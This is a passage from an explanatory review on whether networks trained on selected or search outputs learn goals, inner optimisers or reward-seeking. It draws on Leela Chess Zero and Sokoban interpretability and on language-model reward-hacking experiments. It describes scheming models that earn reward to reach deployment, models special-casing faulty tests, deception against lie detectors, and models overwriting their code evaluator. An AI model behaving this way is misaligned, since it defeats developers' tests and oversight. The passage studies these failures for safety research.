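A search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for solving mazes may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze, so if training favours simple solutions, the network may learn the method.

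Hubinger and colleagues note some pressures against a network acquiring a goal. Training improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. Any penalty on computing time also favours habits over search. Porby adds that a goal other than prediction would have to develop gradually, and that training would push against it until the network could hide it. Porby thinks the most plausible exception is a general-purpose inner search that many predictions already rely on, and that switches to another target too quickly for training to correct.

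Building a search into the system might also make an internal search less useful. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded MCTS reduces the need for any other optimisation. In the row with 100 kinds of situation, for example, habits supply at most 100 bits. If the task requires 125 bits, the network needs an internal search, but if an outside search supplies 50 of them, habits can supply the other 75.

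Removing the outside search would reverse this. The network would again be 25 bits short, and training it to perform as well as the full system would favour an internal search. AlphaZero's network is under this pressure even while the outside search is running. Its loss compares the probabilities from a single pass with the search's visit shares, without accounting for the help the network will get from the search during play. Any computation in the network that predicts the search's result more accurately will lower the loss, and a small internal search might do that. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a network which played chess well without an outside search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Such networks now exist, so researchers can examine them for signs of one.

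If training did produce an inner optimiser, its objective might not be the scorer's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red objects, and the training score wouldn't favour either because both would score perfectly. Distillation has the same problem, since the network has to match the selected answers but doesn't have to represent why they were selected.

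Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser also differs from the definition of a goal used so far. An internal search, like planning, doesn't imply a goal in that sense, and a system might adjust its behaviour to new information without running anything that looks like a search. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Reward as a force on the weights

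Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not inherently produce agents whose goal is reward. Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If it had been trained with rewards for eating pizza, for example, it would choose getting the reward without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. Turner thinks trained agents are unlikely to be like this, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

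The simplest policy-gradient update has this form. An answer y with reward r changes the weights in the direction

r · ∇log π(y).

The reward only sets the size and sign of the change to the weights. The update doesn't require the network to receive the reward as an input or to represent it. If a robot earns reward for picking up litter, the update strengthens the circuits that made it reach out when its camera showed litter. In filtered fine-tuning, the reward is 1 for accepted text and 0 for rejected text, and nothing in the accepted text shows that a scorer approved it.

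Still, a network can model a reward that it never receives. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about how developers train language models. If a computation predicted what the scorer accepts and aimed for it, it would produce accepted answers, and training would strengthen it as it would any other computation that did so. Turner's essay therefore gives good reason to think that reward-seeking isn't automatic, but it doesn't guarantee that reward-seeking won't develop.

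According to a note added in 2023, Turner's essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern disputes Turner's claim and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Gwern points out that AlphaZero's value estimates derive from game results and that training eventually corrects them. Game programs that use MCTS will also sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, because their search counts wins and ignores the margin. A program that had only acquired a preference for captures would not do this.

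Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search on an explicit reward, but denies that this describes AlphaZero as a whole. (AlphaZero's search relies mainly on the network's estimates of who will win, and only sometimes reaches a finished game.)

Gwern and Turner disagree partly because they are describing different systems. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states that an agent's actions aim at from the measure of success that guides its learning. In an agent that stops learning at deployment, only the aims remain active. Gwern's claim seems right for AlphaZero's training loop, which keeps correcting the network towards winning. Turner's seems to better describe the network once it runs without search or further training. That network would probably still give up territory when ahead, because the search often did. If the rules changed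 so that the margin of victory counted, I would expect the network to keep doing this until someone retrained it.

Gwern also cites reward hacking as evidence that current language models optimise reward, but the behaviour alone can't show that they do. A model may exploit a faulty test because it is seeking reward, or because training strengthened that particular trick.

### Motivations that pass the same selection

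*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and a co-author, offers a way to compare these possibilities. It treats a network as a mixture of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions. One way to measure a pattern's influence is to calculate the KL divergence between the network's outputs with and without it. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads to its own selection. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions the network believes will lead to a particular result.

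The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motivation could each earn the maximum:

- **Fitness-seeking** aims at reward, or at something else that directly causes the pattern to keep its influence after training.
- **Scheming** aims at something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power. A schemer earns reward so that developers will deploy it.
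- **A kludge** is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, each active where it pays.

If the scorer is flawed, a model with the motivation that the developers intended will score lower than models with these three motivations. It follows the spirit of its instructions, so it will sometimes fail a faulty test that the others pass.

Selection doesn't separate motivations that earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on how likely each one was at the start. For example, suppose each round of a pass-or-fail filter multiplies a motivation's share by its acceptance rate and then rescales the shares. The starting figures are invented.

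| Motivation | Starting share | Acceptance rate | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge | 70% | 90% | 86.1% |
| Intended | 27% | 80% | 10.2% |
| Fitness-seeking | 2% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Scheming | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |

The kludge is still 35 times as common as fitness-seeking, just as a filter leaves the relative odds of two accepted answers unchanged. The intended motivation is less common than before but hasn't disappeared. The table is only a rough picture, because motivations in a real network can combine instead of competing for shares.

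Mallen lists several factors that could affect the prior odds of each motivation, and they don't all favour the same one. Fitness-seeking and scheming are general, so they may take fewer parameters than a long list of drives, and they also work in new training tasks where the network has no suitable habit. Many different long-term goals lead to scheming, which might make it more likely, though a commenter objects that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Narrow drives are faster, because the network needn't reason about what will lead to selection. If developers use only a few kinds of scorer, a few drives may be all that training requires. Pretraining also matters, since current models often finish training without adopting hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

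In a reply to a commenter, Mallen says that the model also covers systems that generate their own fine-tuning data, though the selection mechanism may be complicated. One complication is that STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original weights each round. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the same network throughout, so it can keep strengthening a pattern. With restarts, a pattern that first appears in round 3 can reach round 4 only through the text it helped to produce. The next network can therefore easily learn a visible habit, but it can learn a hidden motive only if the motive leaves some trace in the accepted answers.

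The model's flexibility is also a weakness. Mallen acknowledges that it can describe any behaviour by positing a motivation to take each action, and regards this as useful because it puts goals and rote habits in one framework. But because any behaviour can be described this way, a motivation, like the calculated rewards, explains little unless it predicts what the network will do in a new situation.

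The model also leaves out some influences that could be large. If training penalises a hack a few times early on, the network may never try a better version of it, so the order of events can matter as well as the final reward. Developers test models and change the training when they dislike the results, which selects against visible misbehaviour but may also favour motivations that are hard to detect. More capable models may also reflect on and revise their own motivations.

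### Would the network act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues' test for agents can be used to compare systems without looking inside them. The formal version counts only changes that a system could take into account before settling on its policy. In the full version of the mouse example, the mouse is on ice and slips to the wrong side 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, these two probabilities swap.

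Kenton and colleagues add a check for whether an agent values something for its own sake or only as a means to something else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese should stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is. If it still adjusts, it has some other reason to care where it ends up. The same check would work on a model that writes fast programs. Suppose its grader stops measuring speed and the model knows this. The model would still have a reason to adapt its programs to a new machine if it values speed, but not if it only wants approval.

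In the earlier case, the operator moves to a new machine on which program A is fastest. Best-of-4 with a live scorer passes the test because it switches to A at once. The distilled network alone continues to produce the same outputs as before, so it fails.

The live system would also fail if its scorer were a reward model that had learned its ratings on the old machine. AlphaZero would be an intermediate case if the rule for winning changed. Its search would score finished games correctly under the new rule, but most simulations would stop before the game ended and rely on value estimates learned under the old rule.

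The remaining case, the distilled network together with its training loop, passes the test after a few rounds. If the operator resumes best-of-4 with the live scorer and trains on the winners, A rises from 13% to 43% after one round, 89% after two and over 99.9% after three, assuming perfect fitting.

How quickly the loop adapts depends on what earlier selection left in the network. If the network had already been through two rounds on the old machine, A would have fallen to 0.03%. Even with perfect fitting, A would then need six rounds on the new machine to become the most common answer. With limited samples, A might never appear among the candidates, and then the loop couldn't adapt.

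A frozen language model given a description of the new machine in its prompt is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues point out that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. New information can't change the policy if the modeller defines it as the whole mapping from prompts to answers, because the weights fix that mapping, but it can if the policy is defined as how the model answers within one conversation. The second definition is more useful for detecting goals, since researchers can vary the information the model is given and observe how it behaves.

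A single suitable adjustment may be memorised, as with GPT-4's advice about aspirin. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a reason to test many changes. In its experiments, a simulated doctor adapts the treatment policy when the researchers alter patients' underlying diseases. Given only these policies, an algorithm can recover approximately how common the diseases are and which one causes the other. It identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the doctor's choices were some way from optimal. So if a network adapts well to a wide range of changes, its behaviour contains a good deal of information about causes, and memorisation is a less likely explanation.

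### Where the predictions differ

All these accounts predict that the network will give the answers its scorer used to accept as long as conditions stay the same, but they differ about what happens when conditions change.

| Account | Expected response when the effects of an answer change | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal agnosticism | Depends on the prompt, with no aim that persists across prompts | The same preference about the world steering behaviour in unrelated contexts |
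| Amortised optimisation | Adapts only as far as the training examples generalise | Solutions far beyond those examples that improve with computing time |
| Learned optimisation | Adapts to serve an inner objective, which may not be the scorer's | No internal search even in varied tasks that seem to need one |
| Reward as reinforcement | Continues the strengthened behaviour, even if reward now lies elsewhere | Reliably choosing reward over the task |
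| Behavioural selection | Depends on which motivation took hold | Motivations inferred in one setting failing to predict behaviour in others |

Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker should accept, even though accepting will lead the developers to retrain it. A model that wants to keep its influence and a schemer that wants to reach deployment should both refuse. A well-behaved model would refuse too, so acceptance is more informative than refusal.

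The accounts conflict most directly over the effect of variety in training. If porby is right, more varied data make a general preference less likely, because such a preference would spoil more predictions. If Hubinger and colleagues and Mallen are right, more varied tasks make a general search or a general motivation more likely, because separate habits no longer cover every case.

Both views could be right, because they concern different kinds of variety. Porby's data come from many sources with conflicting preferences, while the other arguments concern many tasks under one criterion. Data selected by a single scorer are closer to the second kind, however many subjects they cover. An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of tasks and the number of conflicting scorers independently, with the amount of training data fixed. If a general preference forms mainly when there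 are many tasks and only one scorer, covering many subjects would do little to prevent it.

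## Do networks trained on search results plan ahead internally?

Leela Chess Zero is the best place to look for the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues expected, because its policy is trained on search visit counts and still plays strongly in a single forward pass. The most studied Leela network is also an unusually clean case of distillation because, as Jenner and colleagues explain, it was trained on records of searches guided by an earlier network.

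### Signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square.

Jenner and colleagues used this to look for future moves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is what Leela's side would play after the opponent's reply. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network plans this line, its activity on h4 should affect whether it moves the knight.

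To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example with one piece added or removed. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on a weaker network's output. They then used activation patching to replace Leela's activity on one square, at one layer, with that from the altered copy. In the knight puzzle, patching had the largest effect at the altered square in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late ones.

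Across all the puzzles, overwriting the third move's destination square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads. One of Leela's 360 heads often carries information backwards along the planned line, from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

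The probe provides a third kind of evidence. It predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

These results come from a narrow set of positions. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. They discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network failed, leaving 22,500 (2.5%). This is a sensible way to find look-ahead, but the results only describe hard tactical puzzles that the network gets right, and don't show how it chooses moves in quieter positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the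 selected puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the same network on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela plays about half the time. Overwriting activity on the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network weighs the later consequences of both lines.

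Cruz also probed for later moves. Accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still better than on a random network. The head that carries information back from the third move also seemed to do so from the fifth in some puzzles. It responded to the pattern of destination squares whether that came early or late in the line, so the network may reuse one mechanism at several depths. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

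*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* follows the computation through a newer Leela network. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of *features*, simple components that they could often interpret, such as one that responds to an opposing knight. They then measured how much each feature affected a move's probability. For the network's two most probable moves, the lists of the 100 most influential features overlapped by an average of 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. When the network clearly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%.

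The network therefore seems to process its candidate moves mostly in parallel. This may be partly due to its design, because the network calculates each move's final score from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches.

The tracing also exposed a mistake in one position. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off the feature that detected White's own pawn on g2, the checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. One position isn't enough to tell how common this is.

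### Winning moves that the network drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* finds thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The researchers read off a move from each layer with the logit lens, a method that takes the activity after that layer, removes the contributions of all later layers, and passes the result to the network's usual policy output. In a tournament among the resulting players, the one from the second-last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

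In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using the same filters as before, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved and 8,648 forgotten ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network would finish the combination correctly when given the first move.

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice. Most of the forgotten moves are checks, captures or both, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the forgotten lines end in checkmate.

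One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests on them. The third move's destination square again had an unusually large effect. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the single backward connection again lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

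They also tested whether the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was clearly active and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the backward connection removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's most active other connection. So look-ahead produced the intermediate answer in at least some of these puzzles. These figures are lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes.

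In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. This comparison requires running the network again on each of the two resulting positions, so it doesn't mean that the network had already evaluated the right move as winning when it chose another. At the puzzle itself, the value output gave an average of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move, the chance of a win rose to 75.6%. The network's evaluation therefore mostly misses the win until the right move is on the board.

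### Steering against safe play

The choice of quiet moves over sacrifices suggested that a preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. To measure this preference, the researchers used hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much a move drawn from that layer's policy would change each score on average. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from attack.

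They then tried to reverse the shift. They calculated, from positions in ordinary engine games, which change in the network's activity would make it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and added that change at the second-last layer. The share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting. Changes in random directions helped much less.

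This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. However, puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive could help even where it had not dropped a solution. The steered network did also solve 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers steered the network towards attack at an early layer and tracked the right move's probability through the later ones. In the forgotten puzzles that the steering recovered, this probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the final layer. The early steering had mostly weakened the final layer's override, without strengthening the look-ahead.

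The researchers haven't identified how the network implements the lean. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the steering and other causal tests on only one network.

### A lean that the search did not have

Leela's policy is trained to match the results of a search, so the training targets might have favoured the safe moves. To check, the researchers ran the self-play search on every puzzle with the original training settings. The same network whose policy had dropped the right move guided the search, which stopped after a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles.

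| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search's average probability for the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Second-last layer's median probability for it | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Full network's median probability for it | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Training loss at the second-last layer (nats) | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Training loss of the full network (nats) | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The search gave the right move the most visits in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the targets would have pushed the network towards the sacrifice. The network had therefore acquired a lean that the search did not have in these positions. (Its actual training targets came from searches guided by an earlier network, which might have differed somewhat.)

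The losses in the table suggest why training didn't remove the preference for safe moves. The final layer raises the loss by 0.507 nats on a forgotten puzzle and lowers it by 0.503 on a solved one. There are 2.7 times as many solved puzzles, so the final layer lowers the average loss across both groups by 0.23 nats. It also adds about 600 rating points in complete games. Training lowers the average loss over the training positions, which the researchers think most likely didn't include these puzzles. A preference for safe moves that usually matches the search can therefore survive training even if it is wrong in rare positions.

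A preference in the weights can therefore differ from the preference of the procedure that supplied the training data. In each position, the search compares particular moves by looking at what follows. The network learned to predict the results of many such comparisons, and in doing so it learned a general rule that safe moves tend to win, even though nobody selected for safety itself.

### Switching search back on

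The engine's usual search can correct the lean. The researchers compared the normal engine with one that took its policy from the second-to-last layer but kept the full network's value output. The table shows how often each version played the right first move in the forgotten puzzles. A node is one position in the search tree, and with a single node the engine plays the policy's top move.

| Nodes searched | Full network's policy | Second-last layer's policy |
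|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

(The zero in the first row follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles.)

Search succeeds here because the value output is usually right about the position after the sacrifice. The low prior on the sacrifice still slows the search by delaying the first visits to that move. The normal engine needs 32 nodes to do slightly better than the other version with 8. Even after 2,048 nodes, it misses a few more of the forgotten puzzles than the other version.

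The final layer helps on the solved puzzles, but its advantage almost disappears with a little search. The version that uses the second-last layer plays the right move in 76.7% of these puzzles with one node and in 98.6% with 8 nodes. Removing the last layer from the policy would therefore be a poor general fix for a player without search, because the network would lose many solutions it now finds.

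*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also compares Leela with language models that learn by sampling chains of reasoning and strengthening those that reach correct answers. Leela's search can overcome a low prior on a move, because a good evaluation further down the tree directs later visits back to it. Independent samples don't guide one another this way, so a model's bias toward wrong answers could keep it from sampling the correct answers that would reduce that bias. The researchers haven't tested whether this happens.

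### Planning without a search to imitate

Leela was trained on the results of a search, so its look-ahead might be a copy of that search. Studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game, suggest that networks can learn to plan without a search to learn from. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no search procedure to imitate and no separate model of the game. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps its internal activity from one step to the next.

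The researchers trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

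To test whether the represented routes controlled behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short solution and a longer one, then altered the network's activity to represent the longer route. At the most effective layer, the network followed the longer route in 98.8% of attempts when they changed the player's represented path and 80.6% when they changed a box's. Changes in random directions worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively, so the represented plan helped to control the moves.

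Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also explained why the player often walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. The plan represented in the network improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave the network six penalty-free steps to compute before it moved, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

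The network had apparently learned to delay until its plan was good enough. It could use extra time to find better solutions, which a single pass through Leela cannot do. Giving it six free steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

The same researchers distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which means generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They found no clear sign that the network stored a value for each competing plan, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense.

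A later study describes the mechanism in more detail. In Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the researchers found that particular parts of the network's memory, which they call *path channels*, each represent movement in one direction. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The network detects boxes and targets and marks the first squares of possible routes.
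2. Learned connections extend each route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps.
4. Stronger routes suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

The third step is a form of backtracking, and the fourth lets the network settle on a route without necessarily calculating a value for each complete plan. When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

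These studies show that a network can learn to plan without imitating a search, since reward for finishing levels was enough in Sokoban. They don't show whether imitating a search makes planning more likely, because the Sokoban and chess networks differ in their games, their designs and how much computation they can use per move. Researchers could test this by training identical networks on the same game, one from rewards and the other from a search's recommendations, and comparing the plans inside them.

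### Would the planning serve a changed objective?

Whether these networks also have a goal depends on how they respond to new information about how to achieve an outcome.

Some of the interventions come close to such a test. In the checkmate position from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, the opposing rook did not defend the pawn that White's queen could capture. When the researchers altered the network's activity so that it represented the pawn as defended, the probability of the queen's move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This drop could come from a player trying to win or from one that had learned a rule against capturing defended pawns with the queen.

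The Sokoban evidence is somewhat stronger because it includes cases where the network found a new way to the same result. Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training, and the network changed its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

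The network's habit of walking in circles also looks like a means to an end, since it mostly stopped once the network had free steps to compute. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that training may have produced a habit of waiting whenever the plan is incomplete, and the free steps let the network complete the plan before the habit took effect.

None of these experiments changes what counts as winning. A frozen Leela network could not respond to such a change, because its input describes the pieces, recent positions and details such as castling rights, but not the winning condition. If being checkmated now won the game, the network would still produce the same move probabilities for the same position. A human player who hadn't heard about the new rule would also carry on as before, so this doesn't prove that the network lacks a goal. To test for one, researchers need a network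 that they can inform about the rule.

One way would be to train a network on several versions of chess, with an extra input that describes how to win, and then test it on a description it had not seen in training. If it used its look-ahead to pursue the new winning condition, that would be evidence of a goal more general than winning ordinary chess. If it kept looking for ordinary checkmates, its planning would be tied to the objective it had practised. Cruz proposes a related test, using chess with slightly different rules.

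Sokoban has a similar ambiguity. In training, finishing a level always meant putting the boxes on squares marked in a particular way. The planning mechanism responds to the marking, because it starts routes at the marked squares. If a new rule made different squares count, the existing network would presumably still plan routes to the marked ones. Taufeeque and colleagues leave their network's goal as a question for further research.

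The forgotten chess puzzles don't settle the question either. In these puzzles, Leela's network computes a winning line and then plays something else. But its value output at the puzzle position mostly fails to reflect the win, so a player that aimed to win could make the same mistake.

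## Does a network learn the selection rule or whatever else the selected outputs contain?

Leela's network learned to prefer safe moves, although the search it imitated had no such preference. Language models trained on selected answers can also pick up traits that the answers weren't selected for. A filter usually checks one property of each answer, but training makes every token of the accepted text more probable. STaR, for example, kept any reasoning that ended in the right answer.

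### Honest answers that increased cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested what happens when the filter makes no known mistakes. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a list of tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, the model has to add a special case that returns the wrong value for that one input, which the researchers counted as a hack. The procedure had three steps:

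1. The model writes some reasoning and a program for each problem. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) orders it to pass the tests even if it must special-case, and warns that it won't be rewarded otherwise. A second language model judged 28% of the resulting programs to be hacks.
2. The researchers draw ten answers per problem, pick one honest answer at random and filter the results again. They also read many of the examples themselves and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest programs.
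3. They fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed, so that each answer looks like a response to an ordinary request.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems from the same source. Hacking fell when the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples. Training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A commenter on the post noted that this comparison is a little unfair, because ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to. Training on hacks with the prompt removed produced the most hacking.

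The filter had checked the programs but not the reasoning. Half of the accepted reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning discussed adding a condition to satisfy the test, but the final function was correct. In another, the reasoning included a plan to sometimes return the first number to satisfy the tests, but the program always returned the largest. Most of the traces were less suspicious than these. Of ten that the researchers picked at random, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

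The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hacking rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more than a copy trained on the same answers with the system prompt left in.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, where no judge was needed to identify hacks. They think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They weren't very surprised that removing the prompt made the model more likely to hack, but they were surprised that this outweighed the effect of training on examples that all ended honestly. They worry that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could make it hack more, however well the grader detects hacks.

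### What the filter did and what the prompt did

The conditioning formula for filtered answers helps to explain this result. Write g for the prompt used to generate the answers, t for the prompt used in training, and p for the share of answers that the filter accepts. An accepted answer y then has a share of π(y | g)/p in the training data. Compared with the probability that the network already gives y under the training prompt,

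log(share of y in the data / π(y | t)) = log(π(y | g) / π(y | t)) + log(1/p).

The last term comes from the filter and is the same for every accepted answer. When 72% of answers are accepted, it is 0.33 nats, which multiplies each accepted answer's probability by 1.39. The first term on the right comes from the change of prompt. It is zero if the prompts are the same and large for answers that the pushy system prompt made much more likely.

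For example, suppose that with the system prompt the model focuses on the tests in 60% of its reasoning traces, and that it hacks in 40% of those traces and 10% of the others. These figures are invented, but they give the observed hacking rate of 28%. They also mean that half of the accepted traces focus on the tests. Suppose also that without the prompt, the model focuses on the tests in only 10% of its traces.

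| Kind of answer | Original model, no system prompt | Training data | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on tests, honest program | 6% | 50% | 8.3 |
| Other reasoning, honest program | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Hack | 13% | 0% | 0 |

A network that fitted these data perfectly would never hack. But a brief fine-tuning run on 146 examples may change how the model reasons more than how it acts on that reasoning. If the model still hacked 40% of the time after focusing on the tests and 10% of the time otherwise, raising the share of test-focused reasoning from 10% to 50% would raise total hacking from 13% to 25%. In a model that already focused on the tests 80% of the time, a drop to the same 50% would lower hacking from 34% to 25%, which could explain why GPT-4.1 improved.

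A commenter on the post similarly suggested that the model was already likely to give honest final answers, so the examples mainly taught it the unfamiliar reasoning. The commenter added that the model tends to keep its answers consistent with its reasoning. Another commenter expected hacking to fall again with much longer training, as it would if the model fit the examples more closely.

### Reversing the prompts

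If removing a prompt that encourages cheating teaches a model to cheat, adding one might teach it not to. Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues tested this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They generated answers with a neutral prompt or one that discourages misbehaviour, scored them as usual, and trained on them with a more permissive prompt. The prompt term in the formula then favours answers that are more likely under the stricter prompt.

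In one experiment, users asked GPT-4.1-mini for help and mentioned a crude measure of quality, such as the answer's length or whether it contained certain keywords. The researchers sampled 50 answers per request and fine-tuned the model on the answer to each request that scored best on the crude measure. This made the model game such measures more often. When the training prompt told the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria "for fun", fine-tuning on answers selected in the same way made it game them less than it had before training.

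Using the same prompt for generation and training increased gaming, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. An irrelevant training prompt didn't reduce gaming either, so the meaning of the added instruction mattered. The general instruction to overfit reduced gaming more than a description of the exact trick did, which suggests developers don't have to predict every flaw in a scorer.

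The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward model that preferred lies if a lie detector missed them. When the detector caught 70% of lies, changing the prompts in this way reduced deception and raised the reward for honest answers, compared with ordinary training. When the detector caught 95%, ordinary training did slightly better, reducing deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, against 6.0% with changed prompts. The version presented at ICLR 2026 adds a setting in which models can overwrite the function that evaluates their code, and reports that the method prevents them from learning to do so.

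The method may teach a model that it need not follow instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, the training prompt told the model to lie every time, but only 25% of its answers were deceptive at the start. The researchers measured some loss of general instruction-following. They also warn that the benefit may fade over longer training, though they have not seen this happen.

These experiments make it hard to argue that a network simply learns the selection rule. The scorer was the same with and without the changed prompts, but the trained models moved in opposite directions.

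### Does selection strengthen the computation behind an answer?

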